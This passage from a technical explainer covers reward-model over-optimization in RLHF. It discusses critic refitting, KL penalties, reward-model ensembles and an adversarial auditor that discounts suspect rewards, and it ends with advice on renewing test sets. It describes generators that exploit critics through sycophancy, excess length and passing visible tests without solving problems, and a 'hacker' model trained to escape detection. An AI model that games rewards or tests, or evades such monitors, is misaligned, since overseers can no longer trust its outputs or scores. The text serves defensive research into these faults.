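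Refitting after every update would take too much compute, so they refitted after every 100,000 training responses. At each refit they also moved the KL penalty's reference from the starting generator to the current one and reset the value function. More frequent refits gave worse results, perhaps because the value function is inaccurate early in each stage. On a one-billion-parameter model, two refits raised the total training time from 549 minutes to 653.

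A large reward model again provided both the labels and the final judgments in place of people. The table shows the share of prompts on which it rated the generator's output above a reference response.

| Task and generator | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
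| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after two refits. The gains on chat are three or four points, each from a single run.

Most of the gain may come from moving the KL reference rather than from the weights. In a separate run on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the method with one refit reached 68.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original critic reached 67.5%, which accounts for 7.9 points of the 9-point gain. Flattening the weights with powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74% with no clear trend, although the larger powers correct much more strongly. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method. The better evidence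 for weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and unflattened weights, in which the generator came close to the optimum after three stages while ordinary training stalled.

Reweighting needs no new labels, so a developer can use it as a stopgap while people label new text. It requires the starting generator's probability for every labelled response, which a developer who bought or downloaded the preference data may not have. It also cannot train the critic on kinds of text that the old data lack, and a generator that exploits the critic often writes such text.

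### A stronger penalty or several critics

Raising the KL penalty means changing one number, and it requires no labels. In the earlier example, a flawed type of text with a score advantage of 0.7 grew from one response in a thousand to 52% of the output at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.2$ it would reach only 3%. But an equally rare type of much better answer with the same score advantage would also reach only 3%, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the critic is right.

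*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) measured this tradeoff in a simulation where a large reward model supplied the labels and the researchers flipped 25% of them. With a single critic, a penalty of 0.2 stopped over-optimization but substantially lowered the final true score. The researchers then trained five critics on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

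Suppose four critics give one response a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −2, while all five give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. The second has the higher minimum score, and it also has the higher average minus half the variance, 1.5 compared with 0. If the four high scores are wrong, ranking the responses by either of these two more cautious measures avoids the error.

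In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to over-optimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss in performance. The single critic needed a penalty twenty times as large.

Eisenstein and colleagues got a less favourable result with human preference data. Ensembles beat single critics, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but generators still exploited errors that all five members shared. Summaries became too short when the critics scored factual consistency and too long when they scored quality. The two studies are compatible because disagreement reveals errors that vary from critic to critic, such as those due to a random seed, but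 a bias in the human labels affects every member.

Combining critics' scores also requires a shared zero point, which critics trained on pairwise comparisons lack. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

Running five critics takes about five times as much computation as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less computation because they share most of one network or average several critics' parameters. Sharing a network reduces the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, combining the critics from successive rounds did no better than using only the newest one when the critics were small, but it helped more when they were larger.

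### A trained auditor that discounts suspect rewards

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a second model that estimates whether a high reward is deserved. They freeze the critic and train two models against each other. The hacker is a generator that earns reward for high critic scores and for escaping detection. The auditor is a small network that takes the critic's internal activations as input and learns to separate responses people preferred from the hacker's suspect ones. A hacker response counts as suspect if it outscores the preferred response and its activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual direction.

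The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary generator on the discounted reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the critic's score, $A$ the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ the severity of the discount. With $\gamma=2$, a response with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work. A suspect response with a score of −2 would rise to about −0.09, so a developer using a pairwise critic would have to shift its scores first.

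The study compared several defences on the same tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing visible programming tests without solving the problem.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Test gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
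| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Critic retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced every fault more than the alternatives did, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to some of the alternatives. The ensemble used a plain average, the least cautious rule for combining scores, and the retrained critic got one round of the hacker's outputs instead of repeated human labels on the current generator's text. Another limitation is that language models judged the test gaming and the overall win rates.

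On high-scoring examples, the auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of each class. For sycophancy, those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the study reports 0.82 elsewhere, so the two figures must come from different test sets. The auditor is itself a classifier critic, and its accuracy depends on its inputs. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length nearly as well as one trained to detect it, but auditors transferred poorly to and from test gaming, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

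Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a frozen critic and access to its activations, and that it may miss faults that come from the preference data. The method therefore suits a developer who controls the critic and has already seen what the exploitation looks like. Each retrained critic would need a new auditor because its activations are different. Human audits have to cover the discounted reward as well as the original score.

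### Renewing the test set

After retraining, the old held-out set is still useful for checking whether the new critic has become worse on text the old one handled well. It can't show whether the repair worked, because it contains none of the text on which the audit found the gap.

Audit labels used to train the critic cannot also be used to test it, because the critic may have memorised them. Similarly, labels used to set a threshold or fit Platt scaling are not an independent check on that threshold or fit.

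Choosing the best of several critics by their scores on one test set tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, even if none of them trained on that set. Suppose a developer retrains ten critics, each 85% accurate on the generator's text, and keeps the one that scores best on 400 labelled outputs. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 87.7% on average, and the extra 2.7 points are luck. Testing the winner on another 400 labelled outputs, used only after the choice, would give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

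The sample that triggered the pause gives a biased comparison between the old critic and the new one. The developer noticed that sample because the old critic did badly on it, and part of that result may have been chance. Both critics should score a new random sample from the same checkpoint.

Once training resumes, the generator can find errors that the new critic makes and the old one did not. The developer therefore needs to reserve part of the labelling budget for audits after the restart, and to run the first one early.
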